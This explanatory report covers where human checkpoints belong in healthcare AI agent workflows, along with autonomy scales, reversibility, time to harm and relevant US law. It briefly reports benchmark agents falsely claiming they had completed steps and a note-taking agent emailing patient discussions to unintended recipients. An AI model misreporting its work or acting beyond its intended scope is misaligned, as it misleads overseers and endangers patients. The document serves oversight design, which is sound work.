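# Where to place human checkpoints in healthcare workflows run by AI agents: before, during or after the action

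## What AI agents do in healthcare and the three places a person can stop them

An AI agent uses an AI model to plan steps and then carries them out through software tools, such as a records system or a messaging service. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use agents to answer patients' calls, book appointments, take prescription requests and handle insurance paperwork. An agent's mistake can reach a patient before anyone has seen it, so workflow designers build in checkpoints. A checkpoint is a point where a named person must examine the work and can stop or change it. It can come before the agent acts, while it is working, or afterwards, while there is still time to correct mistakes.

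### From advice to action

Most medical software that uses AI only advises. It shows a doctor a warning that two drugs clash, or a score for the risk of sepsis, and nothing further happens until the doctor acts. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, distinguish agents from these older systems by their ability to carry out tasks. The older systems stop at warnings and recommendations, while an agent can query a health record, run a calculation and use the result to choose its next step. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, give an example in which an older tool produces a list of contacts, while an agent phones the clinics on the list and checks the patient's calendar for a free slot.

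The steps that need watching are an agent's actions, which change something outside the agent, such as sending an order, a message or a claim. Much of the rest, such as reading a chart, is harmless in itself. Drafting an order is not an action as long as the draft isn't sent anywhere, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. The same model can draft or place the same order, depending on the permissions the clinic gives it, which is why Ardic (2026) describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment and not as a capability of the agent.

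The label "agentic" is a poor guide to what a product can do. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 and found no shared definition of the term. A buyer learns more by asking which actions the system can complete without a person.

### One renewal, step by step

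Take an invented patient, a woman of 58 who uses lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, and has no refills left. A refill draws on a prescription that is still valid. A renewal needs a new prescription, so someone or something has to decide that she should go on taking the drug. Her request might run like this:

| Time | Step | What has changed outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | She phones to ask for a renewal, and the agent confirms her identity | Almost nothing |
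| 9:02 | The agent looks up her dose, recent blood pressure readings, last kidney test and other medicines | Nothing |
| 9:03 | The agent asks whether she still takes the tablets, and about side effects and new medicines | She has heard the questions |
| 9:06 | The agent finds that 90 more days at the same dose fits the clinic's rules, and fills in a prescription | A draft sits in her record |
| 9:07 | The agent transmits the prescription to the pharmacy | **Commit point:** the pharmacy can start work |
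| 14:00 | The pharmacy dispenses the tablets | She has the medicine |
| Tuesday 8:00 | She takes the first tablet from the new supply | The drug is in her body |

The commit point is the moment an action leaves the agent's control and others can begin to act on it. Here, the main one is at 9:07, when the agent sends the draft to the pharmacy. Before then, a nurse can delete the draft without anyone outside the clinic seeing it. After that, the nurse has to reach the pharmacy, and the pharmacy has to act on the message in time. Each question the agent asks the patient during the call is also an action with its own commit point, complete as soon as she hears it, but the transmission is the action that can result in her getting the wrong drug.

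Other workflows have the same moment, though it is often less clearly marked. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, mentions agents that submit benefit determinations to insurers without a manual trigger, and inbox tools that in some configurations send replies to patients. According to the chapter, failures in such systems are faster and harder to trace than a clinician's misreading of a recommendation, and more likely to cascade before anyone notices.

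Around the 9:07 transmission there are three places for a person.

Pre-execution authorisation goes between the 9:06 and 9:07 steps. Before each renewal goes ahead, a clinician opens the draft, looks at the readings and the patient's answers, and decides whether to approve the prescription.

An in-flight pause happens only if the workflow meets a condition that the clinic has set, so its timing varies. Suppose an agent is handling a patient's lisinopril prescription. It stops and waits for a person if she mentions that her lips swelled up last month, which can be a dangerous reaction to the drug, or if her last kidney test is three years old. If neither is true, the prescription goes out without human review. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a phone agent called Connect Health that has somewhat similar rules. Patients can request refills and renewals through it, but requests for controlled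 substances always go to a pharmacist, and requests outside its scope go to staff along with the context of the call.

The correction window opens at 9:07. A nurse reviews the renewals already sent and calls the pharmacy or the patient about any that look wrong. The window closes when a person can no longer prevent or undo the harm, which could be eight o'clock the next morning for a patient whose lips swelled.

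The pharmacist can also refuse to fill the prescription. This protects the patient, but the clinic can't count it as a review of the agent's work, because the pharmacist normally won't have heard what the patient said at 9:03 and may have no way of knowing that an agent wrote the prescription.

### What happens if nobody answers

Authorisation and an in-flight pause can both hold back a prescription before it is sent, and software vendors use words like "review" and "oversight" for almost anything. The three placements can be told apart by what happens if the person responsible never responds.

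Suppose the clinic receives 100 renewal requests on a day when its reviewer is off sick and nobody has arranged cover. Ten of the requests meet a condition for pausing. Under authorisation, nothing goes out without approval, so all 100 patients wait. With in-flight pauses, 90 prescriptions go out and the other ten stay on hold, part-finished, until someone picks them up. With a correction window, an action stands unless someone reverses it, so all 100 prescriptions go out, including any that are wrong, and each window closes without a review.

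Each of these outcomes can harm someone. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets because nobody read the approval request has also been harmed. A designer can use the test to see which kind of failure the clinic has chosen for when the human part of the system breaks down.

It also identifies mislabelled designs. An approval screen could release the order automatically if no one objects within, say, four hours. That is not authorisation, because silence lets the action through. It works like a correction window placed before the commit point. Similarly, a message telling a nurse that something looks odd does not pause the action if the agent carries on. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* notes that, for agents that manage a patient over a long period, an alert alone does not necessarily change what the agent may do. It proposes that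 crossing a set boundary should automatically suspend or narrow the agent's permissions until a person has made a fresh judgement.

### The A0 to A4 scale, and where authorisation ends

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale of five levels for clinical AI, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November. On the blood pressure example, the levels would look roughly like this:

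| Level | Liu and Liu's name | The renewal at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software displays her readings and the clinic's renewal policy |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software recommends renewing; a doctor writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The agent prepares a prescription that is ready to send; a clinician approves it, and it goes |
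| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The agent sends the prescription itself if she meets the clinic's rules |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The agent manages her blood pressure over months, changing the dose and its own plan as readings come in |

A level applies to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product, so one phone agent can be at A3 for booking appointments and at A2 for prescriptions. The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a human must authorise each case. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the system influences the decision, how far its actions reach over time and how freely its scope can adapt, but these features don't determine the level.

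They name two boundaries on the scale. Between A1 and A2, the software starts to produce something executable, an order that only needs to be released. Between A2 and A3, the order no longer needs that release. They call this second boundary the delegation boundary, and it matters most for placing a checkpoint.

At A2, Liu and Liu require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. Silence doesn't count because it isn't explicit. A protocol that the medical director signed in advance is explicit, and perhaps well informed, but it isn't specific to the patient being treated. A clinician who sees only a drug name and an approve button isn't informed about the prescription, even though the approval is for a particular patient.

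At A3, a person has decided in advance that a whole class of patients, those on a stable dose with recent tests and no worrying symptoms, may have their prescriptions renewed without further review. Pre-execution authorisation no longer applies. The two remaining checkpoints are the in-flight pause, which in effect returns a single case to A2 when something looks wrong, and the correction window, which applies after the prescription has been sent.

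Workflows near the boundary between A2 and A3 are hard to classify. If a doctor approves 80 renewals in ten minutes, clicking on each one, the workflow is formally at A2. It is difficult to see how approval could be informed at seven and a half seconds per patient, and in practice the clinic is running at A3 without the pauses and corrections that A3 needs. The scale is also new, and Liu and Liu say that independent evaluation must still test whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

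Utah, which has piloted prescription renewal by AI, posted draft legislation on November 24 that makes a similar distinction. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft defines three classes of system. "Assistive" systems take no clinical action without a licensed provider's affirmative decision. "Directive" systems act under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the case. "Integrated autonomous" systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Meaningful review requires a provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific individual before it reaches the patient.

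Whether anyone should cross the line is disputed. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), which uses its own four-level scale, holds that clinical AI must progress towards supervised and then full autonomy to realise its full value. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their position seems the better starting point for a designer, because it lets the designer set the level for each action according to the evidence. Its drawback, which PHTI is right to stress, is that an agent at A2 can never work faster than the people who approve its orders.

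### How software engineers and philosophers divide the same ground

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a general review of agent software, describes three common patterns of human oversight. Two of these correspond closely to authorisation and the in-flight pause. In pre-execution approval, the agent pauses before every potentially consequential action. With escalation triggers, the agent runs by itself and halts on signs of risk, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence.

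In their remaining pattern, post-execution review, the agent acts and a person inspects the results "before committing or continuing". This makes sense for programming, where an agent can edit files in an isolated copy of a project and a person can discard the copy before the changes affect anything else. The equivalent in the renewal example is the draft at 9:06, so a clinic that adopts post-execution review in this sense has adopted authorisation, not a correction window. A prescription already sent to the pharmacy has no isolated copy to discard, so a designer who uses the term for review at that stage loses the protection it implies in software.

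*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes a philosophical approach and divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection. During specification, a person sets the task and its limits, including the conditions for escalation. The agent then plans and acts. At inspection, the person reviews what happened and refines the limits for the next run. In the clinic, specification is when the doctors decide which drugs the agent may renew and how old a kidney test may be, and write the triggers for the in-flight pauses. This work is essential, but it isn't a checkpoint because there is no patient's case yet to examine. Inspection may come days or weeks after the action, so it helps a patient who received the wrong tablets only if it falls inside the correction window.

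Baum and colleagues argue for concentrating human effort before and after the agent acts. In their view, reviewing each action defeats the purpose of using an autonomous agent, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only afterwards. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour, most of them trivial. The argument is strong for that sort of work but weaker for prescriptions. A renewal has a clear moment of decision and a clinician can examine it as a unit, so approving each one is at least possible, though it takes a lot of clinicians' time. The argument becomes stronger again as an agent's work spreads out into many small steps, as it would at A4.

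### How far agents are in use in late 2026

AI agents are in daily use in healthcare, mostly on the telephone and in administration. In December the Duke Cancer Institute was extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. A pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's Connect Health can now manage a whole inbound call, including a refill request, and that AWS says it gives no clinical advice. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used it to verify patients' identities on thousands of calls a week since June and plans to add prescription management. In November, *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI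 to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) reported that CVS Health, the insurer Cigna and two makers of clinical software were testing OpenAI agents that operate other programs on screen. The agents' tasks include referrals and prior authorisations, the approvals insurers require before paying for some treatments.

Little of the large research literature covers such deployments. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, provisionally included 557 studies published up to July 2026 and found that they relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert evaluations. Xu and colleagues graded the evidence for 29 agents. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and none had reached the grade for a prospective study of its effect in clinical workflows. The figures from live sites come largely from the companies and health systems involved, and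 many measure call handling. They show that agents save staff time, but not how often an agent makes a mistake that matters to a patient.

Where an agent falls on Liu and Liu's scale depends on the action. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that clinical systems were running under near-total human oversight at the end of 2025, regardless of how they were marketed. In February 2026, PHTI placed most commercial products at the two lowest of its four levels. For appointments, the delegation boundary is already a software setting. AWS lets each health system choose whether the agent books directly or passes the patient's preferences to staff. Agents that renew prescriptions on their own authority remain rare, and Utah's pilots are the main examples.

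## Listing the actions and finding when each becomes hard to undo

Before deciding where to put a checkpoint, a clinic needs to know what its agent can do and how much time staff would have to correct a mistake. It starts by listing the agent's actions. For each one, the clinic records what the action changes, who acts on it next, whether anyone can undo it and what that would take, how visible an error would be, and how a delay would affect the patient. It also records the time to harm, which runs from a wrong action's commit point to the first harm that nobody can undo.

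### Actions nobody meant to permit

Every action that an agent's tools and login allow belongs on the list, including those the vendor's product description leaves out. If the account the agent uses to look up appointments can also cancel them, the list includes cancelling appointments, even if nobody has ever asked the agent to do it. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, note that a hospital can restrict a tool to reading, or to a single patient, and that potential harm generally grows with the scope of a tool's permissions. Some actions on the list therefore need no checkpoint, because the clinic can remove the permission instead.

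*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 case from Ontario in which a note-taking agent made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. The agent transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. A list that described the agent only as "transcribes meetings" would have missed the email, which did the damage.

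The opinion piece *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes that hospitals record, for every agent, who is accountable for it, what data it may access, which actions it may take alone and which need approval. Access to a patient's record doesn't determine whether an agent may message the patient or hand a task to another agent. The list of actions should also include handovers between agents. If one agent can edit the medication list and another renews prescriptions from it, together they can change a patient's treatment even though neither has permission to do so alone.

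The list can only cover agents the hospital knows about. Imprivata, which sells access-management software, commissioned a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 72% said their organisations at least occasionally deploy AI tools without formal IT approval, and 37% described their way of giving agents identities and permissions as ad hoc or unapproved. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 151 leaders by the company Paubox. Nearly nine in ten said that code written with AI normally gets a security or compliance review if it handles patient data. But a review covers only code that someone submits, and 70% had come across an AI-built tool that used such data without IT or security staff knowing.

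Imprivata has a commercial interest in the problem. Both surveys also include tools that may take no actions, so neither gives a count of unapproved agents. But they suggest that asking department heads for a list won't be enough. Searching the accounts that write to the health record, and the outside services that hold access keys, should find some of the agents missing from those lists.

### Whether anyone can undo it

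*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four types. Some change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. Some can be exactly reversed by another action. Some are compensable, meaning that a further step can lead to an acceptable state, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. The rest are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a similar scale but adds a class for actions that are hard to recover from because the repair needs a person or an outside process.

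Waghmare and Sufi also set three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to restore that state. No outside party must have seen, received or acted on the change.

In healthcare the last condition usually fails first. Suppose an agent deletes a patient's penicillin allergy from the record at 10:00. At 10:20 a doctor opens the chart, sees no allergy and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. A nurse notices the deletion at 10:40. She can restore the entry in seconds because the record system keeps old versions, but that doesn't cancel the prescription. In practice the deletion became hard to undo at 10:20, when the doctor relied on it, because the nurse then also had to find and reverse the doctor's decision. The list therefore needs a column for who acts next.

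Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and someone else then changed it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased both changes in every trial. A more selective method kept later changes to other paragraphs, but where the two edits overlapped, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. They tested files and small databases, not clinical systems, but the same thing would happen if a nurse restored yesterday's medication list and so removed a drug that a doctor had added this morning.

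People will disagree about which class an action belongs in. Sufi rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and matched the project's draft classification for only 75. He put 67 in a higher class, partly because of different assumptions about who else might see the change. A clinic should write down its reason next to each classification. It can also copy the project's default of treating an unrecognised action as irreversible.

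Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't make an action easier to undo, because the difficulty comes from what the agent has already done in the world. The remedy is to change the tools, by adding a way to cancel an action or by moving the irreversible step later. A clinic that renews prescriptions might ask whether local pharmacies accept electronic cancellations before deciding how much review it needs.

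### How long before harm

In the lisinopril example, the patient took her first tablet just under 23 hours after the agent sent the prescription. If that tablet could harm her, those 23 hours were the time to harm. If she had run out of tablets and taken one at the pharmacy counter, the time would have been less than five hours. The shorter figure is the one to plan with, because the review and the repair must both be finished before the harm occurs, and an average would be too long for the patients who are harmed soonest.

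The same action can harm one patient much sooner than another, and the severity can vary too. Deleting a penicillin allergy from the record might hurt a hospital patient within minutes and a healthy person years later, if ever. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, places a failure to order magnesium in the highest of four harm levels when the patient's magnesium is below 1.0 mg/dL. An action needs two rows when the patient's condition changes the timing or severity of harm this much.

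Actions the agent fails to take belong on the list too, especially those it reports as done. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal with patients, found that some weaker models reported completing steps they had not carried out. A patient who is wrongly told that her prescription has been renewed will wait for tablets that aren't coming, and the time to harm depends on how many she has left.

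### Errors that pass from one step to the next

Some actions look harmless because they cause harm only through a later action. Suppose the woman on lisinopril also takes spironolactone, another drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. She tells the agent on the phone that she has stopped her aspirin, but the agent marks spironolactone as stopped instead. The wrong entry does no harm by itself. Two weeks later the renewal agent checks her medicine list, finds nothing that calls for a potassium test, and renews the lisinopril. Her doctor then reads the same list and raises the dose. Both steps were reasonable given the list, but correcting it afterwards doesn't undo the missed test.

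The best measurements of this come from outside medicine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly answering questions and programming. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the material contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it. An AI model did the tracing and no human has checked a sample of its work, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

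Clinical tests also suggest, in less detail, that early errors lead to later ones. In one *PhysicianBench* (2026) run, an agent retrieved the record of a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, reclassified her condition as the primary form, and recommended fludrocortisone, which she didn't need and which can cause high blood pressure. The recommendation followed from the wrong diagnosis, so a reviewer who checked only whether the drug suited that diagnosis would have approved it. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found that models that failed at one decision were more likely to fail at a later one for the same patient, although this could also be because some patients' cases are harder.

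In the inventory, an entry in a shared record therefore has the same time to harm as the most urgent decision that depends on it. If an agent renews prescriptions from a medication list the same afternoon the list is edited, the edit is more than clerical work.

### Scoring the risks, and what the scores leave out

Hospitals already have a method for this kind of exercise, failure mode and effects analysis, which they adopted from the aerospace and car industries. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how a team from several professions draws the process as a flowchart and lists what could go wrong at each step, with causes and effects. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. It multiplies these scores to get a risk priority number and works on the failures with the highest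 numbers first.

Here are two failures with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submits a claim with the wrong billing code | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| The agent deletes a true penicillin allergy | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

The method ranks them equally, though the billing error takes up some staff time and the deleted allergy could kill someone. If the team raises each severity by one point, the claim's score rises to 256 and the allergy's to only 216, so the billing error becomes the higher priority. Shebl and colleagues use these same numbers to show how multiplying the scores misleads. The scores are rankings. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying them has no clear meaning.

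Time to harm doesn't appear in the product either. The wrong claim may cause no problems for weeks, while the deleted allergy could do harm in twenty minutes. The closest measure is the detection score, which a recent hospital project, *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, defines as the likelihood of identifying a failure before it reaches the next step or causes harm. A fast error and a slow one that is hard to spot would both score badly on that definition, but they need different remedies. Better information may help a reviewer spot the slow error, but the fast one requires someone to check the action before the agent takes it.

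The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses its own version, which doesn't multiply three scores together. Staff read a hazard score from a table and then work through yes-or-no questions. The questions in the National Center for Patient Safety's *HFMEA Decision Tree* cover whether the hazard is likely and severe enough to need controlling, whether the step is a single point of weakness, and whether staff would detect the failure or already have an effective control. This avoids the worst problems with multiplying scores, but staff still have nowhere to record how many hours they have before an action becomes hard to undo.

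Teams using the method also miss possible failures. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' analyses of two antibiotics with 22 relevant incident reports. Nine of the incidents were of kinds the teams hadn't listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. The sample is small, but people listing an agent's actions can easily overlook its omissions in the same way. The method is still worth using for its flowchart and the discussion it prompts between people who see different parts of the process. A clinic can keep the three scores in separate columns, add the time to harm in hours, and check the list against its own incident reports.

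### What a reviewer could know at each point

The list should also note when the evidence for each decision becomes available. At 9:00 on Monday, the agent planned to check whether the patient qualified and then renew her prescription. A doctor asked to approve that plan would have had no reason to refuse, but nobody yet knew the date of her kidney test or whether her lips had swelled, and the prescription had not been drafted. By 9:06 the draft, the readings and her answers were all available. A reviewer who opened only the finished prescription after 9:07 would see a drug, a dose and a quantity, which would look normal whether or not the agent had asked about side effects.

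Ghafouri measured how much this matters, using AI models as the reviewers. She copied correct runs by agents working in a simulated health record and inserted one error into each copy, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Many of the errors left the agent's final answer unchanged. For these errors, reviewers who saw only the final answer flagged the faulty runs no more often than the correct ones, and they flagged more than half of the correct ones. Reviewers who saw the agent's actions flagged the faulty runs 46 percentage points more often than the correct ones. When they also saw the data the record system returned, the gap rose to 81 points. People might do better or worse than these models, but no reviewer who sees only the final answer can detect a skipped check that leaves the answer unchanged.

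Ghafouri's result is about what the reviewer sees, so a clinic can make later review more useful by storing the evidence with the action. Review is useful only once the proposed action and the evidence for it both exist, so storing evidence does little for an earlier checkpoint. Even after that point, an approval can become outdated before the action is taken. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives the example of advice that is correct only while the medication list and vital signs behind it are current. A draft approved on Monday and sent on Thursday may therefore need another review.

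### Six actions compared

The table below shows when six common actions become hard to undo, assuming one serious error in each. The times are illustrative, and a clinic should replace them with intervals from its own records.

| Action and possible error | What changes, and who acts next | Can anyone undo it? | Time to harm | Visibility of the error | Cost of delay to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
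| **Renewing a medicine** that has caused a dangerous reaction | A new prescription; the pharmacist fills it | Yes, with a call to the pharmacy or, later, to the patient; not once she takes it | Hours to a day | Low: it looks like any other renewal | Small if she has tablets left, serious if she has run out |
| **Ordering a scan** with a contrast dye that is unsafe for her kidneys | An order in the imaging queue; imaging staff schedule it and carry it out | Easily before the scan; afterwards nobody can take back the dye or the radiation | Under an hour in an emergency, otherwise days or weeks | Moderate: imaging staff may check her kidney function | Severe for a suspected stroke, small for routine follow-up |
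| **Messaging a patient** that a worrying result is normal | What she believes; she decides whether to seek care | Only by a correction, which she may not read | Hours to months, depending on the disease | Very low: nobody has a reason to look again | Anxiety, and late treatment if the result is urgent |
| **Changing an allergy entry** by deleting a true allergy | The shared record; every later prescriber relies on it | The entry in seconds; decisions based on it one at a time | Minutes in hospital, perhaps years elsewhere | Very low: staff rarely notice a missing line | Usually small for a deletion, but high for a new allergy |
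| **Booking an appointment** of the wrong type or urgency | A slot in the calendar; the patient and staff plan around it | Yes, if another slot is free | Days to weeks, or hours if her symptoms are urgent | High for a wrong visit type, low for a wrong urgency | The remaining slots may fill up |
| **Submitting a claim** with a wrong code | A request for payment; the insurer processes it | Usually, by a corrected claim and some staff time | Weeks, as an unexpected bill | Low until the insurer or the patient objects | Almost none, since she has had the treatment |

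Of the six actions, the allergy entry is the easiest to reverse on screen but may be the hardest to reverse in practice. A real inventory needs at least two rows for it, with deletions and additions listed separately, because delaying them has different effects. Holding a deletion for review does most patients no harm, but holding a newly reported allergy leaves the patient exposed until someone reviews it.

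Claims and requests for prior authorisation also need to be listed separately, even though both go to the same insurer, often from the same software. A claim sent after treatment can wait for a reviewer without affecting the patient's care, but a patient may be waiting for the answer to a prior authorisation request before treatment can start.

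## Decisions for which the law already requires a person

The law already requires a person to make some of the decisions in a clinic's or an insurer's workflow. In most of the United States, an AI agent can't renew a prescription on its own authority, and in California, an insurer can't let an agent refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. These rules apply however accurate the agent is. A designer should identify these decisions first, since only a legislator or a regulator can change the requirements.

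Of the five sets of rules that matter most, three require a person to decide before the action takes effect. The other two, the US guidance on decision support and the European Union's AI Act, require only that a person be able to question the software or step in.

| Rule | What it demands | At which moment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prescribing law | A licensed practitioner issues the prescription | Before the pharmacy dispenses | In force; Utah has waived some of its own rules for pilots |
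| California's SB 1120 | A licensed professional makes any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Before the decision takes effect | In force since January 1, 2025 |
| Medicare's WISeR model | A licensed clinician makes any decision that a request fails Medicare's criteria | Before the refusal | Began on January 1, 2026, in six states |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | A clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, if the software is to avoid regulation as a medical device | Before the clinician acts on it | Revised in January 2026; not binding |
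| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | A person can understand, override and stop the system | While the system is in use | Does not yet apply to medical devices |

### Who may issue a prescription

Under section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", or as a refill that the prescriber has authorised. The section doesn't mention AI or explicitly require the practitioner to be human. That requirement comes from the states, which decide whom to license. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes state statutes on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth as written on the assumption that only licensed humans can prescribe.

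The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) gives the same reading of state and federal law. It adds that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. A clinic outside Utah can't rely on that, because Utah's waiver covers only Utah's rules and the FDA could later decide to intervene.

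For the woman on lisinopril, the law therefore requires pre-execution authorisation between the draft at 9:06 and the transmission at 9:07. The agent can still do everything up to the draft. If her old prescription had refills left, the agent could pass her request straight to the pharmacy, because the prescriber authorised those refills when writing it.

Clinics often use a looser arrangement. A doctor signs a protocol, and a nurse or pharmacist renews routine medicines under it, seeing each case in the doctor's place. A clinic should ask the state's licensing board whether software could replace the nurse or pharmacist under the same protocol, and get the answer in writing before designing a workflow that depends on it.

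The rules are tightest for controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants. Under the Drug Enforcement Administration's regulations on electronic prescriptions, someone working for the practitioner may enter the data, but only the practitioner may sign. Signing requires two proofs of identity, such as a password and a physical token, and the practitioner may not give either to anyone else. A clinic that stored a doctor's credentials in an AI agent so that the agent could sign would break the rule even if the doctor had agreed. The practitioner may sign several prescriptions at once only if they are all for the same patient.

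### Refusing treatment in California

Prior authorisation usually depends on whether a treatment is medically necessary, meaning clinically justified for this patient. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1120, state law already left such requests to licensed physicians and other competent licensed professionals. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software of any kind, including AI, may not deny, delay or modify care if medical necessity is any part of the reason. According to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, the new law covers health plans, insurers and their contractors, and also plans in Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, as long as that doesn't put federal funding at risk.

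Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to cover twelve sessions of physiotherapy, and the insurer's agent reads the request. Under SB 1120, a licensed professional has to make the decision if the agent would refuse all twelve sessions, or if it would allow only six, because that modifies the request. Setting the request aside for a week could count as a delay, which also requires a licensed professional. If the agent finds that the policy lapsed last month, the law doesn't require one, because the refusal has nothing to do with medical necessity.

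The statute is less clear than most summaries suggest about whether software may approve requests. It allows plan staff who aren't clinicians to approve them, and it sets conditions for how a software tool "bases its determination", which implies that software can make some determinations. Yet it also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a licensed professional, and an approval could be one. The California Department of Insurance's guidance for the insurers it regulates, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats both provisions without reconciling them. The statute probably lets software approve requests, since the ban lists only denying, delaying and modifying, but an insurer that relies on this reading should have its lawyers confirm it.

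SB 1120 is unusually specific about the reviewer's duties. The professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances and, where it applies, clinical history. The written notice to the provider must include the name of the professional responsible for the denial and a direct telephone number or extension.

The law also limits how long a request can wait for that person. A plan normally has five business days to decide after it receives the information it needs, and no more than 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. If it can't meet the deadline, it must tell the provider and the patient in writing why and when it expects to decide. The only reasons the statute allows are missing information, the need for an expert reviewer and the need for a further test, so a staff shortage doesn't qualify.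 So if no reviewer responds, the agent can't refuse the request by default, and the plan can't leave it in a queue. The regulator can fine a health plan for each failure, and a wilful violation is a crime.

### Approval by machine, refusal by a person

Under SB 1120, the workflow must stop for a person if the decision is to refuse a request. On the likelier reading of the law, an agent may approve a request alone.

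When an insurer wrongly approves a scan, it pays for something the patient didn't need, and occasionally the patient has a procedure that does some harm. When it wrongly refuses one, the patient goes without the scan and has to find out why and appeal while ill. The insurer also saves money on each refusal, at least at first, so it has less reason to look for wrong refusals than for wrong approvals.

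Having a person review only the requests the agent would not approve saves a great deal of reviewers' time. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, the agent would approve 850, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing all 1,000 would take about 167 hours, while reviewing only the other 150 would take 25 hours and let the 850 patients get their answers at once.

Having people review only the agent's refusals saves work, but it means nobody checks the approvals. An insurer could reduce its reviewers' workload by letting the agent approve more and more cases, and no reviewer would notice. Seeing only cases the agent has marked for refusal could also lead reviewers to expect that refusal is right. Reviewing a sample of approvals afterwards would deal with the first problem. Mixing some of the agent's approvals, unlabelled, into the reviewers' queue would help with the second, as long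 as it didn't delay patients' answers.

A similar Texas law, Senate Bill 815, passed in 2025, bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The word "partly" may make the Texas rule stricter than California's, because an agent that drafts a refusal for a doctor to sign has arguably helped to make it.

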